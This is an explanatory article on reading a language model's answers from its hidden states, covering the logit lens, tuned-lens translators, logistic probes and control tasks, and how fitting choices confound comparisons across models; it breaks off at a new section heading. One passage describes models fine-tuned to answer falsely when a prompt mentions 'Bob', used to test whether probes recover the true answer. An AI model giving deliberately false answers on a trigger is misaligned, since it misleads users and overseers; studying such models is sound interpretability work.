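# Reading a language model's answers from its residual stream with fitted operators, and comparing the readings across models

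## The residual stream, the readout position and the fitted operator

A large language model computes its prediction of the next piece of a text in many small steps. Each step produces vectors, lists of numbers that hold the model's working state. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, can often turn one of these vectors into a readable answer before the model has printed a word. Most of their methods fit a small operator, usually one matrix or one vector, to a sample of the model's internal states. The reading therefore depends on the fit as well as the model, including how many prompts were used and which layer the states came from. This matters little for a rough look inside one model, but it matters a good deal when comparing a small model with a large one, because a difference in the readings may come from the fits rather than the models.

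### From tokens to next-token probabilities

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, and other models may split it differently (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of d numbers at each token position, and this vector is the residual stream at that position. The number d is the model's width. A stack of layers works on the vector in turn. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier positions (never from later ones), and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the vector at a single position. Neither module overwrites the vector; both add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the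 field, write the state after layer ℓ in essentially this form:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here Attn(ℓ) and MLP(ℓ) stand for what the two modules add. The vector at any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the modules have added up to that layer.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding, W_U. This fixed matrix has one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary, so the product is one score per token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model does this at every position, so it predicts the next token after each token of the prompt.

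### The readout position

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) trace how Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model with 34 layers and a width of 2,560, processes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin" with 92% probability. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the model presumably supplies that link itself.

The last token of the prompt is "is". At that position the model holds 35 vectors of 2,560 numbers each, a starting one and one after every layer. The starting vector encodes the word "is" and nothing about Dallas. Attention has to bring that in, and Zahedi and colleagues could see roughly when it does so in simpler prompts that ask for a country's capital. They overwrote the vector at "Russia" with the one from a matching prompt about Japan. Up to layer 21 this changed the answer to Tokyo. From layer 22 on the answer stayed Moscow, because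 later positions had already picked up what they needed. In the Dallas prompt, the top word for the vector at "is" is "Texas" at layer 25 and then "Austin". (They decoded it with the Jacobian lens, one of the fitted operators below.)

A hidden state is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one position. The readout position is the position whose hidden states we read. For a question with a short answer, this is usually the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first token of its answer from the vector at that position.

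This works only if the answer comes next. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, read factual answers at this position in thirteen models. Base models, which have had no chat training, often respond to a bare question with a narrating token, which pushes the answer to a later position. Ruscio and Thompson therefore put three worked examples before each question, and kept a run only if more than 70% of the fully correct answers began with an accepted answer token. The actual share was at least 94.7%.

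A researcher also has to decide which token counts as the answer. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one are different tokens. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, using its own lens, the version without the space ranks first around layers 20–25, and the version with the space, the only grammatical continuation, overtakes it in the final layers. A researcher who tracked only the grammatical token would conclude that the answer appears later than it does.

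### The logit lens, with nothing fitted

The simplest reading skips the remaining layers. Take the hidden state h at some middle layer, treat it as if it were the final one, and apply the model's own last steps:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

This is the logit lens. It has no parameters to fit, so it is the natural baseline. At the last layer it must reproduce the model's real output, so comparing the two is a simple check on the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) runs this check on every prompt. Ruscio and Thompson have reason to recommend it, because common software returns the last hidden state already normalised and an earlier version of their paper normalised it again. With this error, the reconstructed top token matched the model's own in only 16–88% of cases, depending on the model. After the correction, it matched in 96–100%. The error had distorted several of their numbers and one of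 their conclusions.

The logit lens often works well in the upper layers. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* (2026) applies it to the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in the base version of the same Gemma model. Lower layers give tentative completions such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. The target word's probability also rises late in the 28-layer model in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, staying near zero through layer 21.

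A near-zero reading in an early layer could mean that the model has not yet computed the answer. It could also mean that the answer is present in a form W_U cannot decode, because training fitted W_U only to the final layer's vectors. For example, if one layer rotated every vector and a later layer reversed the rotation, no information would be lost and the output would be unchanged, but the logit lens would produce nonsense in between.

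Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens in effect sets every later layer's addition to zero. Those additions need not average to zero, so the lens can leave out a constant offset that the final steps rely on. The directions along which hidden states vary also drift with depth, and a few coordinates are very large at some layers but not others. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits on that measure. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

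Those models are old, but Zahedi and colleagues made a comparable measurement on Gemma. They compared each word's row of W_U with the direction that, at a given layer, most raises that word's final score on average. If every layer used the final layer's coordinates, the two should point in nearly the same direction. Their average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

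If a reading from an early layer doesn't show the answer, that is weak evidence that the answer is missing. The lens is still useful. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) proposes a replacement for the lens but finds that the lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably in the earlier layers.

### What goes in, what the fit matches, what comes out

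The obvious way to reduce the mismatch is to fit an operator between the hidden state and the answer. What such an operator measures depends on its input, the target it is fitted to match, and its output. The input is nearly always a hidden state from one layer, but the target and output vary.

A translator is an affine map, Ah + b, that carries a hidden state h into the final layer's coordinates. The model's normalisation and unembedding then convert the result into a prediction. The translator is fitted to the model's own output, not to correct answers, so if the model is about to output a falsehood, a good translator returns that falsehood. A tuned lens is a set of translators, one per layer, trained to match the model's output distribution.

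The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, matches how the model's final state responds to small changes in a hidden state. For very small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes this response. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and a thousand prompts to get one d × d matrix per layer. "Fitted" is a slightly loose term for this matrix because the procedure estimates an average and doesn't minimise a loss, though the result still depends on the choice of prompts.

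A probe is a small classifier or regressor fitted to predict a label that comes from outside the model, such as a researcher's annotation of whether a statement is true. For a yes-or-no label, it can be a single vector of d weights plus an offset. A probe can detect information that the model never outputs.

| Operator | Fitted to match | What comes out | What the fit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nothing | a probability for every token | nothing |
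| Translator | the model's own output | a probability for every token | cached states |
| J-lens | the model's average response to small changes | a probability for every token | backward passes through the model |
| Probe | a label from outside | a label or a number | cached states and labels |

Cached states are hidden states saved during an ordinary run of the model. With those and a set of labels, one can fit a probe without running the model again. A translator also needs the final-layer states from the same run. Ruscio and Thompson fit theirs by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) from each layer's state to the final one, so two sets of saved vectors suffice. Training a tuned lens requires gradients, but normally only through the model's last steps. The J-lens requires backpropagating from the final layer to the layer of interest for each prompt, because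 cached states don't record how a small change to them would have affected the model's later computation.

Translators and the J-lens reuse the model's own unembedding, which keeps them small. A d × d matrix for Gemma-3-4B has about 6.6 million entries. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new unembedding for each layer took many more training steps and often gave worse results.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that a language model's architecture makes it likely that one matrix can stand in for a dozen nonlinear layers. The model's last step is linear, so whatever decides the next token must lie along directions that a linear map can read. To test this, Saurez, Lee and Har trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage in place of the unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on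 the same states reached only about 20%, except in runs where the model found a more regular solution. The argument is convincing for the final layer but less so for a middle one, because the theorem assumes linear readability, and the answer need not be linearly readable yet at a middle layer.

### Decodable, used, said

When an operator returns the right answer at the readout position, people tend to draw one of three conclusions: the answer is *decodable*, meaning a named operator recovers it from the hidden state; the model *uses* it, meaning later computation depends on it; or the answer is *said*, meaning the model outputs it. A good reading directly supports decodability, but the other two conclusions need separate evidence.

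In the Dallas prompt, "Texas" is decodable at "Dallas" and again at "is". Zahedi and colleagues edited the hidden states to test whether the model used this information. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the city token changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and across their two-hop questions such swaps could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. At the answer position, the model did not use the state or country. Anyone who read only the last token would see "Texas" followed by "Austin" and wrongly conclude that the model derived the answer from the state there.

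Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied tiny models that complete strings of nested brackets. A probe could decode the nesting depth (correlation about 0.67 on the harder variants), yet removing the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy by 97 percentage points. The models may still use depth, however. Further tests in the paper suggest that the same directions help determine where attention goes, and Barez and colleagues warn that a model can still perform well after information is removed if it has redundant copies. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly finds that the features most aligned with a truth probe in a language model need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

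A model can also use information that a lens fails to show. On antonym and translation prompts, Zahedi and colleagues changed the answer 80–88% of the time by pasting in another word's hidden state, although at layer 4 the J-lens ranked such words only about 200th at their own positions.

Ruscio and Thompson collected questions on which eight models ranked a wrong token first. They counted the right token as readable if its best middle-layer score beat those of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type. The logit lens made it readable in 23–42% of these failures, a translator in 33–43% and a trained probe in 27–31%. A control probe with randomised labels scored 10–15%, so some of this apparent readability is chance. All three readers agreed on only 10–16% of the failures, which is a good reason to name the operator whenever calling an answer decodable. *Causal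 Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures the same kind of gap between readout and answer by subtracting the accuracy of the model's own yes-or-no answers from the accuracy of a linear readout.

A correct first token does not guarantee a correct answer. When Ruscio and Thompson edited the final state to favour the correct first token, the model produced that token in 83–93% of failures but the full correct answer in only 31–38%.

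### The fit protocol and the comparison problem

A fit protocol is the full set of choices that determine a fitted operator: the texts, the number of prompts, the positions, the layer, the target, the loss, the regularisation (any penalty that keeps the weights small), the split between fitting and test data, and the rule for selecting which result to report. Published protocols differ a lot. Belrose and colleagues trained translators for 250 steps of 2^18 tokens, about 66 million tokens in all. Ruscio and Thompson used 1,500 question records, with a tenth of them held out for validation, and Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts. These counts are not directly comparable, because a prompt supplies one example if the fit uses only its last token, and hundreds if it uses every position. For probes, Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report how stable a finding is across random seeds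 and data splits, along with a control trained on random labels.

Readings from two models can be hard to compare even when their translators are fitted in the same way. Suppose one model has width 1,000 and another has width 4,000, and we fit a translator to each by ridge regression on the same 2,000 prompts, reading one position per prompt. The narrow model gets two examples per dimension and the wide one gets half an example. With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many matrices match the wide model's data perfectly, and the choice among them depends on the regularisation penalty. Suppose the translator then recovers the answer on 60% of test prompts in the narrow model and 45% in the wide one. The wide model may form its answers later or in a less linear way, or its translator may just have needed more prompts. The two percentages are compatible with either explanation.

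## Layer translators and answer probes trained on cached states

Translators and probes take the least compute to fit of all the operators. Both are trained on cached states, so trying another layer, penalty or target takes little extra compute. Each of those choices can change the reading, so it helps to know exactly how translators and probes are fitted.

### The affine map and its two usual fits

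A translator estimates the final state as ĥ = A h + b. For a model of width d, A and b together have d² + d parameters, which is about 0.8 million at a width of 896 and 16.8 million at a width of 4,096. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) estimate that separate translators at about six points in every layer of LLaMA-3-405B would have over 200 billion parameters in total.

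Researchers usually fit A and b either by gradient descent on the model's output distribution or by ridge regression to the final state. For gradient descent, let P(v) be the probability the model gives to each token v at some position. Passing ĥ through the model's own normalisation and unembedding gives a second set of probabilities, Q(v). The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

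KL(P‖Q) = Σ_v P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

This is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when Q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under P. Only A and b change during training. A normally starts as the identity matrix and b as zero, so the untrained translator is the logit lens.

Ridge regression leaves the vocabulary out. Collect n pairs of a hidden state and the final state at the same position, subtract the averages, and stack the results as the rows of two n × d matrices, X and Y. The matrix that minimises the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of its own squared entries is

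A = YᵀX (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

and b is whatever makes the prediction right on average. This takes one linear solve, with no learning rate, random seed or stopping rule. *RidgeFill* (2026) uses maps of this kind to estimate the inputs of later layers, so that a model can read a long prompt without running all of its upper layers. One of its test models, Flash-Next, keeps four parallel streams of width 2,560 at each position. For such a model "the" hidden state is no longer a single vector of width d, and the matrix need not be square.

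Squared error gives errors of the same size equal weight in every coordinate. Since a few coordinates of the residual stream are very large at some layers, a ridge fit can be dominated by coordinates that barely affect the next token. The KL loss penalises only errors that change the next-token prediction after normalisation and unembedding, but training with it adds some noise. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained the same full-size translators for GPT-2 Small with three random seeds, and the final-layer divergence ranged from 0.039 to 0.049.

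The two fits also behave differently when they underfit. As λ grows, A shrinks towards zero, so a ridge translator returns nearly the same average prediction for every prompt. A gradient fit that stops too early stays close to the identity, so its readings look like the logit lens. Two researchers who underfit the same layer could therefore report quite different symptoms, both caused by the fitting rather than the model.

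### The tuned lens and other shortcuts between layers

Belrose and colleagues introduced the KL version in 2023 as the tuned lens. Here b supplies the offset that the logit lens leaves out, and A corrects for the drift in coordinates. They trained it on held-out text of the kind each model had seen in pretraining, cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens. They used gradient descent with momentum for 250 steps, with a learning rate that fell linearly from 1.0, gradients clipped to a norm of 1, and a weight decay of 0.001. They tested it on a separate 16.4 million tokens.

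The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its average token probabilities were much closer to the model's own. Its results also varied less from one model to another. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found that the same method worked on Mamba and RWKV, which are recurrent networks rather than transformers. Because Mamba uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the lenses return the input token in its earliest layers.

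A translator can often work on a model it was not fitted to. Belrose and colleagues applied one trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. On general text, the divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with one trained on Vicuna. On chat data they found no significant difference. If one translator reads both models, a difference in the readings cannot come from separate fits, though it could still come from fine-tuning having moved the coordinates. Models of different widths can't share a matrix, so this method can't be used to compare models of different sizes.

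At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted maps between layers by least squares, with no offset or penalty. For a GPT-2 model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, they used one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, or 5.6 examples per dimension. Up to layer 44, the translated state's top token matched the model's choice over 20 percentage points more often than the logit lens's did. In BERT, which fills in masked words, they checked the top five tokens by hand for 50 sentences at every layer. About 85% of the tokens from the translated states fitted the context, compared with 53% when they applied the output layer directly.

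In the early layers of GPT-2, the translated state already gave the model's own top token 28–45% of the time. This doesn't show that the model has often computed its next word by then, because a translator can learn some next words from word-pair statistics alone. If the current word is "United", for example, a matrix can learn to map its vector to "States". Belrose and colleagues argue that training on the model's own output doesn't reward a translator for learning more than the model has learned. That seems right about the model as a whole, but the translator can still reach the output at an earlier layer than the model does. Gurnee and colleagues make a related point in contrasting the tuned lens with their J-lens, noting that the tuned lens can skip intermediate steps. One safeguard that takes little compute is to fit the same translator to the starting vectors, before any layer has run,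 and count only the improvement over that baseline.

A full d × d matrix may also be larger than the task requires. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) passes the hidden state through a bottleneck 1% as wide, which takes 2% as many weights as a full matrix. Pettyjohn and colleagues add a learned correction of rank r to the identity matrix, using 2dr + d parameters. With r = 64 on GPT-2 Small, the correction has a sixth as many weights as the full matrix. Its divergence from the model's output averaged 0.600 across layers, compared with 0.543 for the full matrix. The small and full lenses agreed on the top token 89% of the time at the last layer but 57% at layer 0.

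When Pettyjohn and colleagues cut a trained full-size translator down to rank 64, its final-layer divergence rose by 54%, whereas a translator trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full-size one. Quite different matrices can thus make nearly the same predictions, because they need to agree only on states the model actually produces, and only in ways that affect the output. Split-half agreement, which compares two operators fitted on disjoint halves of the data, is therefore worth checking on their predictions as well as their entries.

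### A complete fit at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B

Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, describes a small translator fit in detail. The aim is to save computation on a phone or laptop, which could print the next token and skip the remaining layers if a middle layer already settles it. The translator, which Kaplan calls a readout, reads layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with 24 layers and a width of 896.

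Kaplan gave the model 60 prompts of each of several kinds, such as requests for explanations or for Python functions. The model always chose its most likely next token, and Kaplan saved the residual stream at every token it produced. Kaplan used the first 48 responses of each kind for fitting and the last 12 for testing. Splitting by response keeps neighbouring tokens of the same answer from ending up in both sets. For the explanatory prose, this gave 9,537 fitting positions and 2,400 test positions.

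That is 10.6 positions per dimension, but the 9,537 positions provide less information than the same number of independent examples would. They come from only 48 responses, and positions within a response share a topic and much of their context.

The target was v*, the token the model itself had chosen, and the loss was the cross-entropy, −log Q(v*). This equals the KL loss with all of the model's probability moved onto its top token, so the fit ignores how close the runner-up came. A started at the identity and b at zero. Training used the Adam optimiser for three passes over the data in batches of 256, or roughly 110 updates for the prose readout.

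Kaplan then measured acceptance, meaning how often the readout's top token falls in the smallest set of tokens that holds 90% of the full model's probability. This is more lenient than requiring the same top token, especially where the full model's probability is spread over many tokens. Each row below gives the results for one fitted matrix on held-out responses.

| Fitted on | Prose | Code | Fact extraction |
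|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.663 | 0.165 | 0.279 |
| Code | 0.419 | 0.622 | 0.261 |
| Fact extraction | 0.177 | 0.072 | 0.773 |
| All three | 0.635 | 0.606 | 0.779 |

When tested on code, this translator finds the right kind of token at only 17% of positions if it was fitted on prose, but at 62% if it was fitted on code. The difference comes only from the choice of text, since the model, layer, loss and optimiser were the same. Someone who saw only the 17% result might wrongly conclude that layer 12 holds little about code.

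The combined readout performs nearly as well as each specialist on that specialist's kind of text. The figures support Kaplan's interpretation that one matrix has room for all three kinds. They don't show that mixing texts would preserve performance with a fixed amount of data, because the combined readout was fitted on all of the specialists' data together, which was 21,162 positions, more than twice as many as the prose readout used.

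Kaplan also tried simpler maps at the same layer. The logit lens had an acceptance of 0.003–0.014, depending on the corpus. A pure rotation reached 0.05–0.10, a rotation with one overall scale factor 0.35–0.47, and an unrestricted matrix 0.61–0.78. The gain from the scale factor is a little surprising, since the final normalisation cancels any overall rescaling. The factor could matter if the map also had an offset, because it would then change the size of the rotated state relative to the offset. The unrestricted matrix keeps a typical direction at about its original length but shrinks some directions by a factor of up to 50, which a rotation cannot do.

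In the last variant, Kaplan kept the affine map and added a nonlinear branch with one hidden layer of 896 units, which tripled the number of parameters. The branch's output weights started at zero, so training began at the fitted affine solution and any change had to come from the branch. Accuracy on the training positions rose to 0.954, but held-out acceptance rose only from 0.638 to 0.645.

Kaplan concludes that the information available at layer 12, rather than the form of the readout, limits the reading. The evidence is not enough to show that the information is the limit. This branch, with about 2.4 million parameters, memorised a training set of at most about 21,000 positions, which shows that it overfits with this amount of data. A nonlinear readout trained on a hundred times as much data might still do better.

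Acceptance is also a poor measure of whether a readout gets answers right. On arithmetic problems, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an acceptance of about 0.87 at half depth. The full model solved all 60 problems, but it solved only 12 when it printed the middle layer's token wherever the readout's confidence passed 0.7. Some of this loss comes from early mistakes feeding into later tokens, but Kaplan also points out that perhaps five tokens in a 200-token response carry the answer. Average acceptance can therefore be high even when the readout fails at those five. Testing whether a readout recovers answers requires scoring it at the answer positions.

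### Logistic probes and how they score an answer

A probe needs far fewer numbers than a translator. For a yes-or-no label, the standard choice is logistic regression, which turns the hidden state into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Here w holds d weights and c is an offset. Given examples with labels y equal to 1 or 0, the fit minimises

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The sum is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label, and the last term keeps the weights small. With fewer examples than dimensions, some w will almost always separate the training labels perfectly. Without a penalty, the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, and the result depends on when the software stops. Many packages use a parameter C, the inverse of the penalty strength, so a larger C means a weaker penalty.

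Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used this recipe to look for the carries in column addition in two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The earlier checkpoint followed supervised fine-tuning, and the final one followed preference training and reinforcement learning as well. Dalton rescaled every coordinate to a standard spread, fixed C at 1 in advance, and reported every layer instead of picking the best. At the last prompt token, the probes identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the earlier checkpoint and 74% in the final one. Always guessing the more common label would score 57%. For the digits of the sum, the probes scored about 23%, slightly below the 25% from guessing.

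The carry result is fairly convincing, although pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction did not make the model act as if the carry had changed. The failure on digits is less informative, and the digit may well be in the hidden state. The fits used at most 192 problems at a width of 4,096, or under 0.05 examples per dimension, and a ten-way label is harder to learn than a two-way one.

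The training sets for the two checkpoints differ in size and difficulty because Dalton dropped responses that ran past the token limit. This removed none from the earlier checkpoint but left the final one with only 125 training problems, including 17 with six digits instead of 64. The published accuracies use the same test problems for both checkpoints, but the gap of about three points could still come from either the fit or the model.

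A probe can also classify proposed answers as correct or incorrect. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used one to test whether models encode more facts than they express. They ran the model on a question followed by a candidate answer, took a hidden state, and trained a logistic probe to predict whether the answer was correct. Because the input already contains an answer, the probe measures whether the model's state separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas a reading from the last token of the prompt shows which answer the model is about to give.

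For each question, they took every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and counted how often the correct one scored higher. This fraction, K, applies to any scoring method, including the model's own probability of generating the answer. One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B produced these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
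|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The generation probability orders three of them correctly, so its K is 0.375. The probe orders all eight correctly, so its K is 1. But every probe score is below 0.5, so using the probe as a classifier with that threshold, instead of ranking its scores, would reject both correct answers.

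The training set had 2,000 questions, 500 for each of four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author). Gekhman and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly when it always took its top token. They worried that a probe trained on a mixture of known and unknown questions might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer, which doesn't help to choose between candidates. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They trained one probe per layer, chose the layer on a development set of about 200 questions, and tested on about 1,700 others.

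The probe performed very similarly with 1,000 and 2,000 training questions. Each question supplies two examples, so at these models' widths the full set has about one example per dimension and the half set about half that. This check is better than those in most papers, but it compares only two similar training set sizes. It cannot show whether 10,000 questions would change the result, or change it more for one model than for another.

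The probe's K was higher than that of the best external score in all twelve combinations of three models and four relations. The relative gap averaged 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

There is good evidence that these models hold factual information they don't express, but the last two figures are much weaker evidence that Gemma leaves more unexpressed than Llama does. Each gap is measured against the best external score, which in every case came from asking the model whether a proposed answer was correct. Llama's gap was much larger against the other external scores, so its small figure partly reflects how well it answers that one prompt. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the external scores used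 none. A trained combination of several external scores might close some of the gap, but recalibrating a single score would not, because that leaves the ranking within each question unchanged.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe's high accuracy alone does not show that the knowledge is in the model. With enough labelled examples, a flexible enough probe could learn to answer from a hidden state that contains nothing useful except the words of the question, and the knowledge would then be in the probe.

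In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked models how many animals of one kind a passage mentions. In Qwen3-8B, ridge probes explained over 99% of the variance in the count, but the model picked the right digit only 13.7% of the time, even when restricted to the nine digit tokens. The directions that encode the count were nearly perpendicular to the digits' rows in the unembedding, which would explain why the model fails to output the right digit.

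However, the probe read an average over the positions where the animals appear, so someone had already located the things to be counted. It also explained 97.7% of the variance at layer 0, before most of the model's computation. Garcia's attempted repair is a closer test at the position where the model answers. It retrained only the nine digit rows of the unembedding, which amounts to fitting a nine-way linear probe to the final state, and raised accuracy to 60.7%. The count is partly decodable there, though less cleanly than the averaged states suggest.

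Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn unaided. They worked with ELMo, an older language model, and probes that label each word with its part of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training could have encoded these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control:

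| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes' accuracies on the real task are practically identical, but the large nonlinear probe could have got most of its score by memorising. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Dropout, the most common regulariser at the time, did not reliably help, but smaller hidden layers, a well-chosen weight penalty and, on this task, fewer training examples did.

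Comparing layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. The same reversal could happen between two models, since a probe on the wider model has more weights it can use to memorise.

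*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that the random control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control gives it the same tag everywhere, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. A low score shows that a probe is bad at memorising words. It doesn't rule out other ways the probe could compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's states. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check, and it seems reasonable for word-level labels.

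The control is harder to apply to questions and answers because it relies on the same words recurring in the test data. If every test question is new, a probe cannot learn the random label attached to each one, and accuracy on the control falls to chance whatever the probe's capacity. The random labels have to depend on something that does recur.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer when patched in elsewhere. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by learning position alone. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link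 to individual states. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by a margin that position alone could not produce. The average gain in AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random success above a random failure, was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Shuffling all the labels without such groups is a weaker but useful test. Accuracy on properly held-out data should then be at chance, so anything higher points to leakage or a lenient scoring rule. The shuffled run has to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer, because the best of 32 noisy layers will usually score above chance on the data used to choose it.

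Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, measures the effort of learning as well as the final accuracy. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. With K possible labels, the first block of n₁ examples costs n₁ log₂ K bits, because no probe exists yet. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

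total bits = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

The sum covers every later example, and p(label) is the probability from the probe trained on the blocks before it. When the hidden states encode a label simply, new examples add little to the sum once the probe has seen a few, whereas a label that the probe has to memorise or work out keeps adding more for longer, even if accuracy ends up the same. The total in effect summarises the learning curve, so it reflects differences that accuracy at one data size would miss. It still depends on the block sizes, the penalty and the type of probe, which need to match before two models' totals are comparable.

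One can also test a probe on prompts where its label and the model's output disagree. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer falsely when the prompt mentioned Bob and truthfully when it mentioned Alice. Probes trained only on the Alice prompts still predicted the true answers on the Bob prompts. This rules out the possibility that the probes merely read the answer the model was about to give, but not that they computed the true answer themselves, so the test complements a control task.

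### What a nonlinear operator adds

A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the coordinates. Suppose a hidden state stores two yes-or-no facts along separate directions, and the label is whether exactly one of them is true. No weighted sum separates the two labels, but a probe with one small hidden layer can. If a model stores some answers in a form like this, a linear probe will miss them, as it mostly did in Saurez, Lee and Har's modular-division model.

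In the same example, the risk is that the model may have stored the two facts without combining them, and the probe did the last step. A linear probe can also compute part of the answer itself, as the 71% on random tags shows, but it has fewer ways to do so. The gains from nonlinearity look small so far, at 0.1 points of tagging accuracy for Hewitt and Liang and 0.007 of acceptance for Kaplan. Both results come from particular tasks and budgets, so they don't show that nonlinear probes never help.

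A nonlinear probe is also harder to examine than a linear one. A linear probe for a yes-or-no label has one direction, w, and the reading is the hidden state's position along it. Garcia could compare such directions with the rows of the unembedding, and Dalton could push hidden states along them to see whether the answer changed. In a nonlinear probe, the direction that most affects the output differs from one hidden state to the next, so there is no single vector to test. Two nonlinear probes can also make identical predictions with weights that look unrelated, because reordering a probe's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions. Split-half agreement therefore has to be measured on predictions.

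Kaplan's zero-started branch is a sensible way to test whether the extra flexibility is useful, because it keeps the linear reading and isolates the nonlinear part's contribution. The comparison should also include control labels. If the branch raises accuracy on random labels as much as on real ones, the gain probably comes from the operator memorizing labels rather than from additional information in the model.

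## Operators built from averaged Jacobians

Researchers fit translators and probes to make predictions, so the operator includes any pattern that improves those predictions, even one the model's later layers don't use. The J-lens is computed from how the model responds to small changes. Researchers can apply its matrix in the same way as a translator's, but its readings mean something different, and in some tests they differ a lot from the translator's.

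### Slopes in many dimensions

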